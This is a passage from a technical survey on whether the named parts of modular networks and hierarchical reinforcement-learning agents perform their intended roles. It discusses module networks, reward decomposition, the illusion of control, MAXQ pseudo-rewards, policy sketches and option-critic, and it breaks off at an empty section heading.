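Subramanian and colleagues found that, on images, networks whose modules more faithfully did what their names describe were no better at handling new combinations of modules, and the least faithful network tended to do best. This was unexpected, because modules that do what their names describe should keep working when they are recombined. One test trained the networks on short programs and tested them on longer ones. Another trained them on programs with at most one "filter" and tested them on programs with two or more. A third tested them on a pair of modules that had never occurred together in training.

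The text network gave the opposite result. Its training questions involved maximums and "greater than", and its test questions involved minimums and "less than". It scored 32.3 on the new operations with correct programs but no module labels, and 78.3 with module labels.

One possible explanation is that a new operation such as "minimum" can work only if the modules before it pass on the right numbers, while the flexible count module can make up for bad inputs even in a longer program. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the module labels also gave the text network extra information about numbers and dates, which might have helped it even if the modules had not become more faithful.

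Berlot-Attwell describes another case, in which one kind of module network failed to generalise to CLOSURE, a set of questions that recombine familiar operations, even when given correct programs. A redesigned version, whose modules pass each other much shorter lists of numbers, generalised almost perfectly on all but one family of questions. Its developers had expected the shorter lists to help. Berlot-Attwell objects that they also made other changes, such as sharing weights between modules and giving every module access to the image, so the cause is uncertain.

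A designer can also have most of the modules written by hand instead of trained. In the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which Berlot-Attwell also reviews, a programmer writes operations such as counting, and training determines only how the system recognises objects' properties. Training therefore cannot make "count" do the filtering, but a programmer has to write every new kind of operation. Berlot-Attwell credits the design with perfect traceability, which holds for the fixed steps. The learned concepts could still have the wrong meanings, as they could in the car, whose rule was also fixed.

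### A richer answer, and a module that nobody reads

*CLEVR-Ref+* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports results that are much more favourable to module networks. The network receives a computer-generated scene and a phrase such as "the green cylinders to the left of the brown sphere", and has to produce a mask marking the exact pixels of the objects described. A final module called Segment turns the preceding module's output into this mask. Because the modules before Segment all produce outputs in the same format, Liu and colleagues could attach the trained Segment module after any step and compare the result with the correct mask for that step.

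Nearly all the modules did their intended jobs. The task probably helped, since a mask contains far more information than "true" or "false", and the counting theorem suggests that more informative answers allow fewer wrong solutions. The scenes were also simpler than photographs.

The exception was a module called Unique, which should pass on the one object that earlier steps selected. After Unique, the overlap with the correct mask fell by 0.66 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The module often seemed to select everything except the right object, though not consistently. After the next module, the mask was normal again. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the network uses Unique as a preprocessing step for later modules.

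The phrase templates may explain this. Only two module types, Relate and Same, can follow Unique, so Segment never came directly after it in training. Unique's output therefore didn't have to make sense as a mask, as long as Relate and Same could use it. Unique may even have passed on the right object in a form that Segment could not use. A designer could test this by training on phrases that end with Unique, which would also give the module direct feedback on its role.

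### How the connections between modules matter

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) studied how the arrangement of modules affects what they learn. Each image contains five scattered letters and digits, and each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. In the hardest version, the training questions pair each first character with only one second character, which leaves 144 of the 5,040 possible questions for training and 4,896 for the test.

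One experiment compared two layouts of three modules. In the tree layout, one module handles the first character, another handles the second, and the last receives both outputs and judges the relation between the characters. In the chain layout, the first character's module passes its output to the second character's module, which passes its output to the relation module. The tree answered questions left out of training almost perfectly. The chain did barely better than guessing on them, even though it had little trouble learning the task when training covered all the questions.

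A likely reason is that the chain lets the second module use information about the first character. If A always appears with B in training, the module can learn to handle the pair without learning to find B by itself. The tree doesn't give the second module that information. For the same reason, blanking out other words helped "find" with the llamas.

Bahdanau and colleagues then had the networks learn which layout to use. In the hardest version, networks that began with a 10% probability of using the tree stayed with the chain and got between 32% and 48% of the new questions wrong, depending on the type of module. Networks that began at 50% had an average error below 2%. In another experiment, they fixed the tree but let each module learn which words to attend to. The average error was 27% when each character had one partner in training and about 3% when it had two.

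These experiments test answers to new questions rather than each module's output, so they are only indirect evidence about the modules' roles. They do show that when a designer lets training choose how the modules connect, the resulting plan may fit few questions beyond those used in training.

### Newer systems with named parts

In many later systems for answering questions about images, a language model writes a program that calls existing tools, such as an object detector, and training on the final answers doesn't change those tools. *Visual Program Distillation* (2024) reports that the programs can leave out necessary steps or add spurious ones, and that even a correct program cannot recover when a tool gives a wrong output. This inability to recover lowers accuracy, but it also makes right answers less likely to hide a faulty tool.

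The plan, however, is no longer reliable. Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues had people check 100 programs that had produced correct answers, and about a third of the programs were wrong (*Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, 2024). Most of those needed substantial rewriting. Training the program writer on correct answers can reinforce these faulty programs. Panagopoulou and colleagues instead generate new test images with expected answers and prefer programs that pass, which reduced programs that were right for the wrong reasons by 40%.

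Other designers still train the parts. *Detecting Defective Wafers Via Modular Networks* (2025) describes a network with one module for each stage of chip manufacturing, and presents this match between modules and stages as a way to make the network interpretable. The Layer-count network's plan also matched its task, so a match alone is weak evidence about what each module computes.

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) copies each layer of an existing language model four times and names the copies, or experts, "language", "logic", "social" and "world", after networks in the human brain. A *router* sends each word or word fragment to one of these experts. Training starts with 3,055 examples in which another language model has assigned each sentence to an expert. The router then learns to make similar assignments, and the whole system is then trained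 end to end on 939,000 examples without these labels.

In the model that AlKhamissi and colleagues tracked, the routing hardly changed during this last stage, so a small amount of early supervision seems to have given the experts roles that lasted through the much longer training on text alone. Removing the logic expert sharply lowered mathematics scores, while removing the social expert raised them slightly. The router's use of the social expert correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much a sentence is about mental states.

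Tests borrowed from neuroscience gave more mixed results. The test for mathematical and logical reasoning picked out the logic expert, but the language test favoured the language expert in early layers and the world expert in later ones. The test for reasoning about other minds was poor at identifying the social expert, perhaps because it used only ten pairs of examples. A name like "logic" is also much broader than "find dogs". Removing an expert can show that mathematics depends on it, but can't show that the expert does all the logical reasoning or that it does nothing else.

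The results also show that more capacity doesn't always blur roles. When the experts shared *attention*, the part of each layer that gathers information from other words, the intended roles appeared in a model with one billion parameters but not in one with three billion. When each expert had its own attention, the roles appeared in both. These experts work side by side, and a router chooses between them, whereas Layer-count came after the modules whose work it could do. Accuracy was mostly close to that of an ordinary model with similar training, but sometimes lower. On a broad test of knowledge, for instance, the three-billion-parameter version scored 45.4%, compared with the ordinary model's 48.6%.

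Designers can also wait until after training to name the parts, in the spirit of McDermott's advice. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes reinforcement-learning networks in which training encourages separate groups of connections to form. Disabling any one group largely removed the agent's ability to move along a particular axis, so the researchers could name each group after the movement it controlled. The names then rest on evidence from the start, but the designer gives up choosing the division of labour in advance.

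## Assigning a reward to each part in modular reinforcement learning

In modular reinforcement learning, several modules with names such as "food" and "safety" run side by side. At every step, each module scores every available action, and an *arbiter* uses the scores to choose one. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses the example of a rabbit on a 5 × 5 grid that has to find food and avoid a wolf. A single learner has to distinguish 25³ = 15,625 arrangements of rabbit, food and wolf. A food module that tracks only the rabbit and the food has to distinguish only 25² = 625, as does a safety module that tracks only the rabbit and the wolf.

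The score is usually an *action value*, the total reward the learner can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterward. The simplest arbiter adds up the modules' values for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

### Why the total leaves the roles open

Suppose the modules give these values and training checks only the total:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
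| Food | 3 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

The agent goes left. If the two modules exchange their values, food gives 1 and 2, and safety gives 3 and 1. The totals are still 4 and 3, the agent still goes left, and the training error doesn't change. But the module named "food" now computes the value of safety, and vice versa.

The exchange would mislead anyone who uses the values to explain the agent's choices. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues explain choices this way in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by comparing actions on each type of reward. After the exchange, this comparison would give safety as the reason for going left, although going right was safer.

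There are infinitely many such changes, since adding any function f of the state and action to the food values and subtracting it from the safety values leaves every total the same. Training can't undo the change, because an error in the total shifts both modules' values in the same direction by the same amount, whichever concern caused the error.

Restricting each module's inputs removes some of this freedom, as it did for the car's detectors. If the food module gets no information about the wolf and the safety module gets none about the food, f can depend only on the rabbit's position and move. Training could still add 5 to the food value of some move and subtract 5 from its safety value, but it could not make the food values depend on the wolf.

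Training on several tasks can also determine each module's role. Carvalho, Filos and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators*, train modules on tasks that give different, known weights to the same goals. The modules learn signals whose weighted sum matches each task's reward. If a step earns 1 when food and safety each have a weight of 1, and 2 when the weight on food is doubled, then food must have contributed 1 and safety nothing. With only the equally weighted task, swapping the two contributions would match the reward just as well.

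The most direct remedy is to split the reward and train each module on its own share. A food module that gave the safety values would then make errors on its own reward, so training would correct it. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduces a version of this design called HRA. The paper tests it on a grid with five fruits in ten possible places, using one output per place. The same network did clearly better when trained on separate rewards than on the total. When each output received only the agent's position and its own fruit, training on separate rewards worked even better, while training on the total worked less well than before.

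### The illusion of control

A separate reward determines what a module forecasts, but the forecasts can still be wrong because they depend on what the agent does next, which the arbiter decides.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this problem in a design where each module learns from its own reward and the arbiter adds the values. They compared two standard learning rules. Both move a module's value for the current action towards a target, where r is the module's reward for this step, Q is its own action value, and γ is the *discount factor*, which reduces the weight of later rewards:

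- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action the arbiter actually takes next)

Russell and Zimdars showed that modules lead to the best overall policy when they use Sarsa and to a worse one when they use Q-learning. Q-learning evaluates each module as if that module would choose all the later actions. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, credit Russell and Zimdars with naming this error the "illusion of control".

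An example from Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, shows how bad the result can be. An agent stands between two fruits worth 1 each, and the episode ends when it takes either of them. One module receives the reward for the left fruit and the other the reward for the right. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning gives:

| Action | Left-fruit module | Right-fruit module | Total |
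|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Waiting has the highest total, so the agent waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it keeps waiting forever. Each 0.9 would be correct if its module chose the next move, but the agent can't go both ways. Laroche and colleagues compare this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good options. The cause is different, because waiting has a higher total than moving toward either fruit, so choosing randomly between equally good actions would not help.

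Sarsa removes the error. While the agent waits, each update multiplies the value of waiting by 0.9, if every update goes all the way to its target. After six updates the total has fallen from 1.8 to about 0.96, and the agent takes a fruit. If it goes left, the left-fruit module's value for waiting settles at 0.9 and the right-fruit module's at 0. The total is then 0.9, the true value of waiting one step.

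Laroche and colleagues call a state like this an *attractor*. Attractors can occur without a "wait" action or an episode that ends early. In another of their examples, the agent has a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. A step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two. With γ = 0.9, walking into the wall has a total of 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, while a step towards a fruit has 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.36. The agent therefore keeps walking into the wall, although it could collect all three fruits.

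A lower discount factor, γ, can prevent this. If every move can be undone and no reward is negative, a γ of at most 1/(number of actions − 1) rules out attractors. With four moves, that limit is one third. Laroche and colleagues tested several versions in Pac-Boy, a maze with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts. With Q-learning and γ = 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4 it played almost perfectly, but when the researchers added noise to the rewards, it could not reliably detect distant fruits. Modules that learned from the arbiter's choices also played almost perfectly with γ = 0.9, and noise affected them much less.

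The guarantee for learning from the arbiter's choices requires every module to receive the full state. A food module whose input leaves out the wolf can't predict when the arbiter will turn away from the food. The designer must therefore choose between small modules and a guarantee of accurate forecasts. However, Laroche and colleagues never saw learning fail to converge in their experiments.

There is some disagreement about what a module's value means once the module learns from the arbiter's choices. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) write in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* that it has no "specific semantics", such as the expected return from that module's reward, until the values are added together. This seems too strong, because once learning has settled, the equation that Laroche and colleagues give for the value describes the module's expected reward under the arbiter's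 policy. That is not the most reward the module could get if it were in charge, but it is arguably what a designer wants a module named "food" to predict.

### High scores with inaccurate forecasts

The original HRA rule has the illusion of control because it updates each module using the next action with the highest value for that module. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares this with the rule of a later system, RD², which uses the next action with the highest total value. Van Seijen and colleagues knew that HRA's summed values were generally not the true optimum, but accepted this because the separate values were easier to learn and could still produce a good policy.

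A third kind of forecast is the reward a module would receive if the agent moved at random from then on. Every module's forecast is then based on the same future behaviour, so the values add up correctly and there are no attractors. The forecasts are still wrong, because the real agent doesn't move at random. On the fruit task, this version of HRA did best.

In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, HRA with random-move forecasts scored 25,304 points from the usual start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. HRA also had a lot of built-in knowledge about the game's objects, but its result shows that a very high score is possible even when no module forecasts what will actually happen.

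The inaccuracy did cause problems near ghosts. In Pac-Boy, agents whose forecasts assumed random moves avoided fruits near the ghosts, since moving randomly there often means running into one. An early version of the Ms. Pac-Man agent reached about 10,000 points and then got worse as it learned more. When only a few pellets remained, the negative values for ghosts outweighed the pellets' values, and the agent struggled to finish levels. Van Seijen and colleagues solved this by rescaling the values for scoring points to between 0 and 1 and reducing the weight for ghosts.

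### Different reward scales and other arbiters

Even accurate modules can combine badly if their rewards have different scales. In Simpkins and Isbell's rabbit world, the food module gets a reward of 1 for eating and −0.1 for every other step, and the wolf module gets −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every step without it. Simpkins and Isbell then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as if another programmer had written the module, and an arbiter that added the modules' Sarsa values settled at a lower score. The wolf module's forecasts were the same in different units, so it still had the right role, but it had too much influence.

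Simpkins and Isbell cite a proof, based on Arrow's theorem about voting, that no arbiter can have five desirable properties at once when the agent has three or more actions. Such an arbiter would accept any set of modules, respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives, ignore changes of scale, and prevent any one module from always getting its way.

Simpkins and Isbell's own arbiter, Arbi-Q, learns which module to follow in each state from a separate reward for the agent's overall success. It never adds the modules' values, so multiplying the wolf rewards by ten did no harm. Using Q-learning in the modules did no harm either. The comparison somewhat favours Arbi-Q, because its reward was also the score used to judge the agents.

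Following one module at a time also rules out compromises. Suppose the food module assigns left, middle and right the values 3, 2 and 0, and the safety module assigns them 0, 2 and 3. Adding the values selects the middle, with a total of 4, but an arbiter that always takes one module's highest-valued action never chooses it.

Rietz and colleagues use strict priorities instead. A less important module may choose only among actions that are nearly as good as the best one for every more important module, so it can't override safety, however large its rewards are. The designer still has to define "nearly as good" for each module, in that module's own units, but doesn't have to decide how much food is worth how much safety.

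### When feedback keeps modules independent

Separate rewards are one way to stop an error in one module from changing another. In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) ask more generally which learning rules can prevent this. In their example, one restaurant cook heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and a third wraps the burritos. If bad meat makes customers ill, their complaints should change only the second cook's work.

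In their systems, each module scores one action instead of representing one concern. They require the modules' learning signals to be independent, given what happened in the episode and what the modules were like before the update. Roughly, knowing one signal must not help describe another more briefly. A designer can check this before training by looking for a hidden quantity that feeds into several signals.

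Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, fail the test because the probabilities must add up to 1, so every module's signal contains the same normalising sum. Methods that add up rewards over several steps also fail, because their signals share that total. Methods that look only one step ahead, such as Q-learning and Sarsa, pass if the modules share no weights and no two steps in the episode lead to the same state. By the same reasoning, training the food and safety modules on their total fails, because both receive the same error.

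Chang and colleagues trained agents on short sequences of decisions and then changed the task so that one decision had to be different. Their one-step method relearned more efficiently than PPO, a common policy-gradient method, in all nine cases. When only the last of three decisions changed, the one-step method was 13.9 times as efficient. PPO seemed to unlearn the first two decisions, which were still correct, and then relearn them. Giving PPO a separate network for each action didn't make it as efficient as the one-step method. In a different test, where agents returned to an old task after learning a new one, separate networks alone seemed to be enough.

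These were very small tasks, and the independence holds only within a single update. Over many updates, each module affects the states the others learn from. Independence also doesn't make forecasts accurate. In the example with two fruits, neither module's Q-learning update uses the other's values, yet both modules' forecasts about waiting are wrong.

### Competing drives and a robot swarm

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) reports practical benefits from separate rewards. The agent moves around a grid to keep four internal levels, similar to hunger and thirst, close to a target of 5. One version has a single network and a combined reward. The other has a Q-learning module for each level and adds the modules' values. Both versions have about the same total number of parameters.

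The modular agent reached stable levels sooner and needed almost no deliberately random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one module determines the action, the others gain experience from actions they would not have chosen. Both agents used γ = 0.5, which limits the illusion of control. At that value, waiting in the two-fruit example would be worth 1, no more than taking a fruit.

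Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one level at 20. The modular agent kept the other three stable, while the single network did not recover. The reward formulas may explain much of this difference. The single network's reward depends on changes in the square root of the summed fourth powers of the four levels' deviations from their targets. If three levels are 1 away from their targets, a small improvement in one of them earns roughly a hundredth as much reward when the fourth is stuck 15 away as when it is also 1 away. The modular agent's separate rewards don't shrink like this, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having separate modules.

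Modules can also work reasonably well together without separate rewards. In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026), simulated robots collect items while trying not to get in each other's way. Each robot has eight modules, one for each sensor direction, and all eight receive the same reward regardless of what each contributed. The modular design needs 16 states instead of the 256 that a full-state learner needs. The modular robots generally did about as well as a standard hand-written avoidance method in two arenas but fell behind it in a third.

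Shtossel and Kaminka then replaced the reward, which had included an estimate of how much each robot hindered the others, with a purely selfish one. The full-state learner did much worse, but the modular robots did about as well as before. Shtossel and Kaminka say they have no explanation for this.

Learning may control only a small part of what the modular robots do. A module whose sensor detects no neighbour always recommends its own direction, whatever the reward. So when only one of the eight sensors detects a robot, seven of the eight recommendations are fixed. The arbiter then picks a direction at random according to the recommendations. Researchers could test this possibility by making the modules that detect a neighbour recommend random directions. If the robots still collected as many items, their robustness would come from the fixed rule rather than from learning.

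## Defining subtasks and their endings in hierarchical agents

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a higher level chooses a subtask, such as "leave the room", and a learned policy for that subtask controls the agent until the subtask ends. The higher level then chooses again. Only one subtask policy acts at a time, so these agents don't need an arbiter like the one that combined the food and safety modules.

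*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes each subtask policy as an *option*. An option consists of the states in which it may start, a policy for choosing actions, and a *termination function*, which gives the probability that the option stops when it reaches a given state.

A part of a plan can also end at the wrong point. A "leave the room" policy may stop short of the door or carry on into the next room, and the agent will still reach its goal if the next policy compensates. How far a policy can depart from its name in this way depends on how much the designer specifies about each subtask. In MAXQ, the designer specifies when a subtask ends and how good each ending is. With policy sketches, the designer supplies only a sequence of symbols, and with the option-critic, only the number of options.

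### End conditions and pseudo-rewards in MAXQ

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) uses the example of a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid. The taxi has to fetch a passenger from one of four marked places and deliver the passenger to one of them. The main task calls the subtasks "Get" and "Put", and both call "Navigate", which drives the taxi to a marked place. For each subtask, the programmer specifies an end condition, the actions and other subtasks it may use, and a *pseudo-reward*. The pseudo-reward is an extra number, used only in learning, that represents how desirable each possible ending is.

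Each step gives a reward of −1, and a delivery gives 20. Suppose the taxi is one step from the passenger, and the destination is seven steps from the passenger. MAXQ computes the value of this situation as the sum of three pieces: −1 for driving to the passenger, −1 for the pickup, and 12 for the rest of the task (20 for the delivery, minus 7 for the drive and 1 for the putdown), for a total of 10. The piece for "Navigate" is the same whichever subtask called it. The designer can also leave the passenger out of the input to "Navigate", so that it can't learn to drive one way for "Get" and another way for "Put".

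### Two kinds of optimality

A subtask can be performed perfectly and still lower the total reward, as in this simplified version of another of Dietterich's examples. A robot has to leave a room with two doors and then go to a goal outside it. Each step gives a reward of −1.

| | Near door | Far door |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the door | 3 | 5 |
| Steps from the door to the goal | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 9 |

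If both doors have a pseudo-reward of 0, the best policy for "leave the room" uses the near door, because it is 3 steps away and the far door is 5. The whole trip then takes 13 steps. This solution is *recursively optimal*, meaning each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's own rewards, given the policies of the subtasks it calls. A solution is *hierarchically optimal* if no other solution that fits the hierarchy earns a higher total reward. Here the hierarchically optimal solution uses the far door, and the whole trip takes 9 steps.

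Both policies leave the room, so both satisfy the end condition, but which one has the right contents depends on the part's role. Only the near-door policy fills the role if it is to leave as quickly as possible, and only the far-door policy does if it is to leave by the door that best suits the rest of the trip. The name "leave the room" could mean either, so the designer has to write down which role is meant before anyone can judge the part.

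The near-door policy is easier to reuse. If the goal moves, it is still the quickest way out of the room, whereas the far-door policy may have become a detour. Dietterich aims for recursive optimality because the agent can then learn each subtask without reference to the task that calls it, and so reuse what it learned. The far-door policy contains some knowledge of the larger goal, a little like the stair-builder that Demski and Garrabrant did not want to turn into a second house-builder.

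In the near-door solution, the robot takes four steps too many, although no part breaks its specification. The car with the faulty detectors, by contrast, had a perfect score even though one of its parts had the wrong contents.

### What the pseudo-reward can repair

The designer can make the two kinds of optimality agree by setting each door's pseudo-reward to the value of the rest of the trip, which is −10 from the near door and −4 from the far door. "Leave the room" then scores −13 through the near door and −9 through the far one, so the agent takes the far door.

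Only the difference of 6 between the doors matters, but it has to be right. A difference of 3 would be enough for this starting point. But if the robot starts one step from the near door and six from the far one, the totals are 11 and 10, and with a difference of 3 the robot would choose the wrong door. A very large difference fails too. If the doors are one and eight steps away, the near door is better by one step, but a penalty of 100 would keep the robot from using it.

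The designer therefore has to know much about the rest of the task to define its first part. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin (1995) that starts with guesses and revises them after solving the problem. The method reaches the hierarchical optimum, but it has to solve the problem repeatedly and isn't always faster than learning without a hierarchy. In his own work, Dietterich mostly assigned 0 to intended endings and a fixed penalty, such as −100, to all others. This keeps a subtask from ending in the wrong kind of place, but it doesn't help the agent choose between two acceptable doors.

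Dietterich also suggests defining several copies of a subtask with different pseudo-rewards and letting the higher level choose among them. For example, the designer could replace "leave the room" with "leave by the near door" and "leave by the far door", so that each copy has one intended ending and is named for it. He thinks earlier researchers overlooked the problem because their subtasks had only one possible end state.

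A pseudo-reward can't make up for a badly chosen end condition. Suppose the subtask for the second room counts as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room, a natural choice since the first room's subtask also ends at the doors. From most of the second room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the first room. Its subtask there is to leave the room, so it returns to the second room and loops forever, even though both policies do what their definitions require. Dietterich fixes this by counting only the goal as success in the second room, but he warns that such bugs can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

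The pseudo-reward can also distort the higher level's decisions. With pseudo-rewards of −10 and −4, "leave the room" has a value of −5 − 4 = −9 from the original starting point. If the higher level used that figure, it would count the four steps to the goal twice, get −13, and might choose a worse subtask. Dietterich's algorithm therefore learns two values for each subtask, one with the pseudo-reward to guide choices inside the subtask and one without it for the higher level to use.

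### Policy sketches and the missing boundary

*Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) gives the agent much less information. In its crafting game, inspired by Minecraft, the designer annotates each task with a *sketch*, such as "get wood, use workbench" for making a stick. Each symbol has its own neural network, which chooses actions until it chooses a special STOP action, and then the next symbol's network takes over. The agent gets a reward only for finishing the whole task and is never told what "get wood" means, so an arbitrary name such as G0034 would work just as well.

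Suppose there is only one task, which takes ten steps and has two symbols, the first of which is "get wood". The network for "get wood" can stop before the first step, after the last step, or at any of the nine points in between. In all 11 cases the agent takes the same ten steps and earns the same reward, even though "get wood" may do the whole task or none of it.

Sharing symbols across tasks narrows the choice of where one subtask ends and the next begins. The sketch for a plank is "get wood, use toolshed", while sticks require the workbench instead. Suppose that each task takes ten steps and that the first six, up to picking up the wood, are the same. The "get wood" network receives the state of the game but not the name of the task, so it can't send the agent to the toolshed in one task and the workbench in the other. If it continued past the sixth step, it would cause a detour in at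 least one of them. That leaves seven places for the boundary, from before the first step to after the sixth. The sketch for rope, "get grass, use toolshed", also limits how early the boundary can come. If the "use toolshed" network always began by fetching wood, it would waste steps when the agent already had its grass.

Even this doesn't settle the boundary between subtasks if the networks' input includes what the agent is carrying. "Use toolshed" could learn to fetch wood when the agent has nothing and to go straight to the toolshed when it has grass. If "use workbench" also fetched wood when necessary, "get wood" could stop immediately, and the agent would still make planks, sticks and rope without taking any extra steps.

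After training on all the crafting tasks, the agent completed 89% of them. A single network that received the whole sketch as input completed 49%, and separate networks for each task completed 44%. Andreas and colleagues then excluded two tasks with four symbols from training. When the agent received the sketches for these tasks but no further training, it completed 77% of its attempts, compared with 1% for the single network. When it had to learn which symbols to use, it completed 76%. Andreas and colleagues take the 77% as a sign that the networks had discovered the behaviour the symbols suggest.

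One of the two new tasks, making an axe, is weaker evidence than it looks, because its sketch is identical to the first four symbols of the sketch for getting a gem. That was a training task, so the agent had already practised the exact sequence. Making a bed does combine subtasks in a new order, since no training task goes from using the toolshed to getting grass. If the 77% is a simple average of the two tasks, the agent made the bed at least 54% of the time, even if it always made the axe.

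That is fairly good evidence that each network stops at a point where an unfamiliar successor can take over, but it is not direct evidence of what each network does. To test that directly, someone could run "get wood" by itself from many starting points and check whether the agent has wood when the network stops. None of the reported scores measures this.

### Two ways for options to collapse

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) uses no symbols. The designer chooses the number of options, and the agent learns their policies, their endings and the choice among them from the task reward. The options have no names, so none can fail to do what its name says. An engineer can name them after training, once there is behaviour to describe. In the game Seaquest, for example, one of two options specialised in moving the submarine up and the other in moving it down. In a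 small four-room world, options were more likely to end near doorways, although nobody had marked doorways as subgoals.

The options may also stop being useful subtasks, either because every option lasts a single step or because one option runs the whole task. The reward does not prevent either outcome because it depends on the agent's actions, not on which option chose them. The same ten actions can come from ten one-step options, two five-step options or one ten-step option. In principle, one option's policy can contain the best action for every state. A higher level that chooses a new option at every step can do equally well if the options together include the necessary actions.

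The learning rule favours the one-step collapse. When the agent arrives in a state, the option-critic computes the current option's *advantage*, A = Q − V, where Q is the value of continuing with that option and V is the average value of the options the higher level might choose there. Training makes the option more likely to end in that state if A is negative and less likely if A is positive. But if the higher level always chooses the option with the highest value, V equals that value, so A can't be positive. The rule then never lengthens an option, and it shortens one whenever another seems slightly better, even if the difference is only an estimation error.

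### Charging for a switch

Bacon and colleagues countered this in their Atari experiments by adding a margin of 0.01 to A. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) interpret the margin as a *deliberation cost*, η, which is a penalty for ending an option. The update then uses A + η. Suppose continuing is worth 5.00 and choosing again is worth 5.01. Then A is −0.01, and without the penalty, training makes the option end sooner. With η = 0.02, A + η is +0.01, and training makes the option last longer.

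Without the cost, the probability of ending rose quickly to 100%, so each option lasted one step. With the cost, the options in the maze game Amidar lasted for long stretches and ended only at certain intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction. The cost also affected the scores:

| Deliberation cost η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
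| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

*Final scores for the version that counts only the immediate cost of switching.*

All four scores rose as the switching cost increased to 0.02, then fell at 0.03. Another version, which also counted later switching costs, was more erratic and scored 0 in Hero at its lowest setting. Harb and colleagues point out that the effect depends on the cost's size relative to the values in the game, so games with many high rewards need a larger cost. If η is larger than anything the agent could gain by switching, A + η is positive in every state, and training pushes towards the other collapse, in which one option runs the whole task.

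Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, object that a fixed cost needs careful tuning for this reason. They also discuss a cost that shrinks as an option runs longer, but warn that it could let one prolonged option dominate. Their own cost is the value of the current option minus the value of the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. For example, if the current option is worth 5, the cost of ending it is 1 when the best alternative is worth 4, and 0 when the best alternative is worth 6.

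The agent can't learn this penalty by maximising its total reward, because the penalty only lowers that total, so training would reduce it to zero. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train it separately to match the gap. In one of their experiments, the agent steered a ball through a maze whose target moved halfway through training. In the first ten episodes after the move, agents with the learned penalty succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed one.

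These penalties all affect how long an option lasts, but they don't specify what it should do. An option that runs for fifty steps can still combine half of one subtask with half of another.

### A separate reward for each option

Giving an option its own reward makes its task more definite. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tried this on the dungeon game NetHack and on smaller games built from it. In one of these, the agent faces more zombies than it can fight at once and has to retreat to a temple to heal. One option gets a reward for increases in score and another for increases in health. A controller trained on the score decides which option to run and for how many steps.

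The controller chooses each option's length in steps from a list of powers of two. Running an option once for eight steps earns about as much reward as running it twice for four steps each, so the reward again gives the controller little reason to prefer one length over another. The controller also gets a bonus for varying its choices. Henaff and colleagues argue that this bonus keeps it from always choosing the shortest length, which they did not see it do in their experiments.

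Each agent trained in NetHack for 30 billion steps. A hierarchical agent with only the task reward did no better than a *flat* agent, which has no hierarchy. Adding the health reward to the flat agent's task reward didn't help either. The agent with both a hierarchy and separate rewards scored higher than all of these. Its options also behaved differently from each other, and each increased its own reward, which is better evidence about their roles than the score alone.

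Each option learns as if it would stay in control forever, whatever the controller does next. This is the illusion of control again, but it does less harm here because the controller doesn't choose by adding up the options' values. Learning this way also keeps an option's training target from shifting whenever the controller changes. The drawback, as with the near door, is that nothing trains the health option to leave the agent well placed for the next fight.

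The designer doesn't have to write these rewards. In a variant that Henaff and colleagues tested on the smaller games, one option kept the task reward, and the others were rewarded for being easy for a classifier to recognise from the state of the game. This agent learned more slowly but reached a similar final score. Its options behaved differently from one another, but a designer could name them only after seeing what they did.

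### Managers, workers and goals that change their effect

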